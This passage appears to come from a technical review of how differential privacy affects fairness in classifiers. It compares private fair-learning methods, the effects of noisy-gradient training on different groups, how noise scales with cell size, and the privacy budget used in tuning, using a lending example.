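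| Method and data | Private information and $\epsilon$ | Fairness measure | Non-private fair baseline | Private result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, Communities and Crime | Group, central, meaningful values | Equalized odds | No matching figure | Good trade-offs |
| Learner and auditor game, Communities and Crime | Group, central, above 100 | Equalized odds | No matching figure | Good trade-offs only at these values |
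| DP-FERMI, four tabular data sets | Group, central, 0.5 to 9 | Demographic parity* | No matching figure | Gap 80% below an earlier private method's |
| DP-FERMI, Adult and Credit Card | Group, central, 0.5 to 3 | Equalized odds | No matching figure | Gap 97% below an earlier private method's |
| Two-step learner, Adult | Group, local, several values | Equalized odds | No matching figure | Smaller gap and lower accuracy than step one |
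| DP Plug-in, Adult and other set-ups | Group, central, 1 | Equal opportunity | No matching figure | Better than the linear program in three of four |
| CDP-Fair, Adult and law school | Whole record, central, several values | Demographic parity* | Fair thresholds without noise | More errors, approaching the baseline as $\epsilon$ grows |
| Optimal randomiser, Adult and COMPAS | Group, local, 1 | Demographic parity* | FairProjection | Same accuracy, smaller gap |
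| Optimal randomiser, Bank, student grades and German credit | Group, local, 1 | Equal opportunity | FairBalance | Similar or higher accuracy, equal or smaller gap |

The baselines in the last two rows are different fairness methods, not the same method without noise, so these rows don't show that privacy leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. The randomiser's 5.6-point advantage in accuracy on Bank shows that FairBalance gave up a lot of accuracy to reduce the gap on those data, and a stronger baseline could reverse the result.

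No row for the central algorithms gives the accuracy lost to privacy at a fixed true positive rate gap. The law school and Adult results for CDP-Fair are the best substitute, but they probably overstate the loss for a lender that needs attribute-only privacy, because CDP-Fair also hides features and labels, which takes extra noise.

### Private training without a fairness constraint

Many developers train private neural networks without any fairness constraint. They usually use noisy-gradient training, which shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a set length, called the clipping norm, and then adds noise to the sum of the gradients. The privacy guarantee covers the whole record.

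*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on how differentially private training affects different groups. In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that accuracy fell more for some groups than for others in tasks such as classifying faces and judging the sentiment of tweets. They identified group imbalance as a main cause. A model fits a small group less well, so that group's records tend to have longer gradients and lose more of their influence to clipping. With a clipping norm of 1, for example, a gradient of length 1.25 loses a fifth of its length and one of length 5 loses four fifths.

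Later work found the same effect with small imbalances and weak privacy. A large group can also suffer more if its data are more complex and so produce larger gradients. Very strong privacy can make groups more equal, but only by making the model's decisions more random for everyone.

In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues replied that much of the damage came from careless tuning. Earlier studies had reused a non-private model's settings, such as the learning rate, for private training. When de Oliveira and colleagues tuned the private model itself, it was not necessarily less fair than the non-private one. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, whereas most earlier studies had used accuracy.

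A theoretical bound from the same year, by Mangold and colleagues and cited by Xue and Yu, also suggests that the effect is limited. They show that, for fairness measures that change only gradually with the model's parameters, the fairness of a private model approaches that of its non-private counterpart as the number of records grows. The difference is smaller when the model classifies most people by a wide margin. Suppose privacy noise can move an applicant's score by at most 0.03, and 4% of qualified applicants in group 0 and 10% in group 1 score that close to the threshold. The noise can then change the true positive rates by at most 4 and 10 percentage points, and the gap between them by at most 14. But if the non-private model is unfair, the bound only ensures that the private one is about as unfair.

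Demelius and colleagues re-examined the question on six data sets. They trained private networks at $\epsilon = 5$, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for tabular data and $10^{-6}$ for images, and used significance tests to compare them with non-private networks. For the smaller tabular data sets, they tried 384 combinations of settings for private training. The table shows the results for models chosen by accuracy. The equalized odds columns are the closest to equal opportunity because they use the larger of the differences in false positive and false negative rates.

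| Data | Accuracy difference between groups | After tuning | Equalized odds difference | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Worse | Improved | Worse | Harm removed |
| LSAC | No significant harm | Improved | No significant harm | No significant change |
| COMPAS | Worse | Harm removed | No significant harm | No significant change |
| ACSEmployment | No significant harm | No significant change | Worse | No significant change |
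| CelebA | Worse | No significant change | Worse | No significant change |
| MNIST | Worse | No significant change | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Privacy lowered overall accuracy on all six data sets, and tuning recovered some of the loss on each. Its effects on fairness were less consistent. Privacy worsened the accuracy difference on four data sets, and tuning removed the harm on one of them. It worsened the equalized odds difference on three of the five data sets where that measure applies, and tuning again removed the harm on one of them. On ACSEmployment, anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm to equalized odds.

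These results support part of de Oliveira and colleagues' claim. Tuning the private model is usually better than reusing non-private settings, which gave erratic accuracy and fairness. But tuning does not reliably make the private model as fair as the non-private one. Choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would probably add little, because the most accurate private models had similar accuracy differences.

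Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a version of noisy-gradient training that scales all gradients down together so that clipping distorts their direction less. After tuning, it significantly reduced the accuracy difference on two of the six data sets, CelebA and MNIST. It rarely did harm, so it is a reasonable option, but it does not replace a constraint on the true positive rate gap.

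### The privacy cost each group bears

Another way to judge a private model is by how much privacy worsens its performance for each group. Demelius and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Tran and colleagues measure this as excessive risk, the expected loss of the private model minus that of the non-private model. They consider a large difference in excessive risk between groups unfair.

Equal losses from privacy do not guarantee equal opportunity. In the running example, the non-private true positive rates are 0.80 for group 0 and 0.60 for the other group. If privacy lowers them to 0.75 and 0.55, each group loses five percentage points, but the gap is still 0.20. If privacy lowers only group 0's rate, to 0.70, the losses are unequal, but the gap halves to 0.10.

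The two standards agree when the comparison starts from a non-private classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly and measures the loss in true positive rates. Suppose that classifier has a rate of 0.76 in both groups, and the private one has rates of 0.74 in group 0 and 0.68 in group 1. Privacy lowers the rate by two points in group 0 and eight in group 1, and the six-point difference between these losses is the new gap between the groups. This is another reason to compare private classifiers with a fair baseline, since a lender that started from an unconstrained model could report equal losses from privacy while leaving the original unfairness in place.

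### What makes the cost large or small

Much of the variation between studies comes from the size of the smallest cell (combination of group and label) and from where the noise is added. In Adult, the smallest cell is women with high incomes, who make up 3.6% of the records, or about 1,300 people when 75% of the records are used for training. The table shows the error, in percentage points, that privacy noise adds to the measured gap in true positive rates, assuming both groups' true positive rates are about 0.6.

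| $\epsilon$ | Central noise | Randomised reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 41 |

Sampling error adds about 1.5 points in every case. With central noise, a lender using the linear program on Adult should therefore lose very little to privacy until $\epsilon$ is near 0.1. Randomised reports already add more error than sampling does at $\epsilon = 1$. On a data set like Communities and Crime, central noise would add about 2 points of error at $\epsilon = 1$ if the smallest cell had 100 records. A result on Adult is therefore a poor guide to what a small lender would lose.

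Access to the attribute at decision time also matters, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Jagielski and colleagues infer from their experiment that banning use of the attribute in decisions may be extremely burdensome for small data sets that also need differential privacy. But their group-aware and group-blind classifiers came from different algorithms, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the game's heavier noise. DP Plug-in is group-blind and still did better than the group-aware linear program in three of four set-ups. The ban probably reduces accuracy less when the features predict a person's group fairly well and the algorithm needs only a few noisy quantities.

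Model size also matters. With DP-FERMI, logistic regressions with about a hundred inputs gave useful results at $\epsilon$ between 0.5 and 9, while the network for face images needed $\epsilon$ of at least 10.

### Old data and unpaid tuning

Most of this evidence comes from a few public data sets. Five of the six studies discussed at length here use Adult, which draws on the 1994 US census and is used to predict income, not repayment. Each record in Communities and Crime describes a place, so it is unclear how hiding one record's attribute would protect any person's privacy. The Parkinsons data contain about 5,800 voice recordings from only 42 patients. Hiding the sex on one recording does little to protect a patient who has more than a hundred others, and a random split puts recordings from the same patients in both the training and test data.

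Tuning can use far more of the privacy budget than the final model. The $\epsilon$ values of 384 training runs at $\epsilon = 5$ add up to 1,920, before counting repeated runs for cross-validation. Methods for private tuning use much less of the budget, but Demelius and colleagues did not use them and note that they are hard to combine with cross-validation. They also cite tests in which tuning leaked very little in practical settings. Those tests suggest that tuning adds little risk from realistic attacks, but a lender that promises a particular $\epsilon$ still has to count the tuning.

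Trade-off curves also leave out some privacy loss, because they show many private classifiers as if a lender could choose among them with no further loss. This is nearly true of the linear program, which can reuse one release of the noisy shares for any number of tolerances. With the learner and auditor game or DP-FERMI, each point on the curve requires a new training run, which would use more of the lender's privacy budget.
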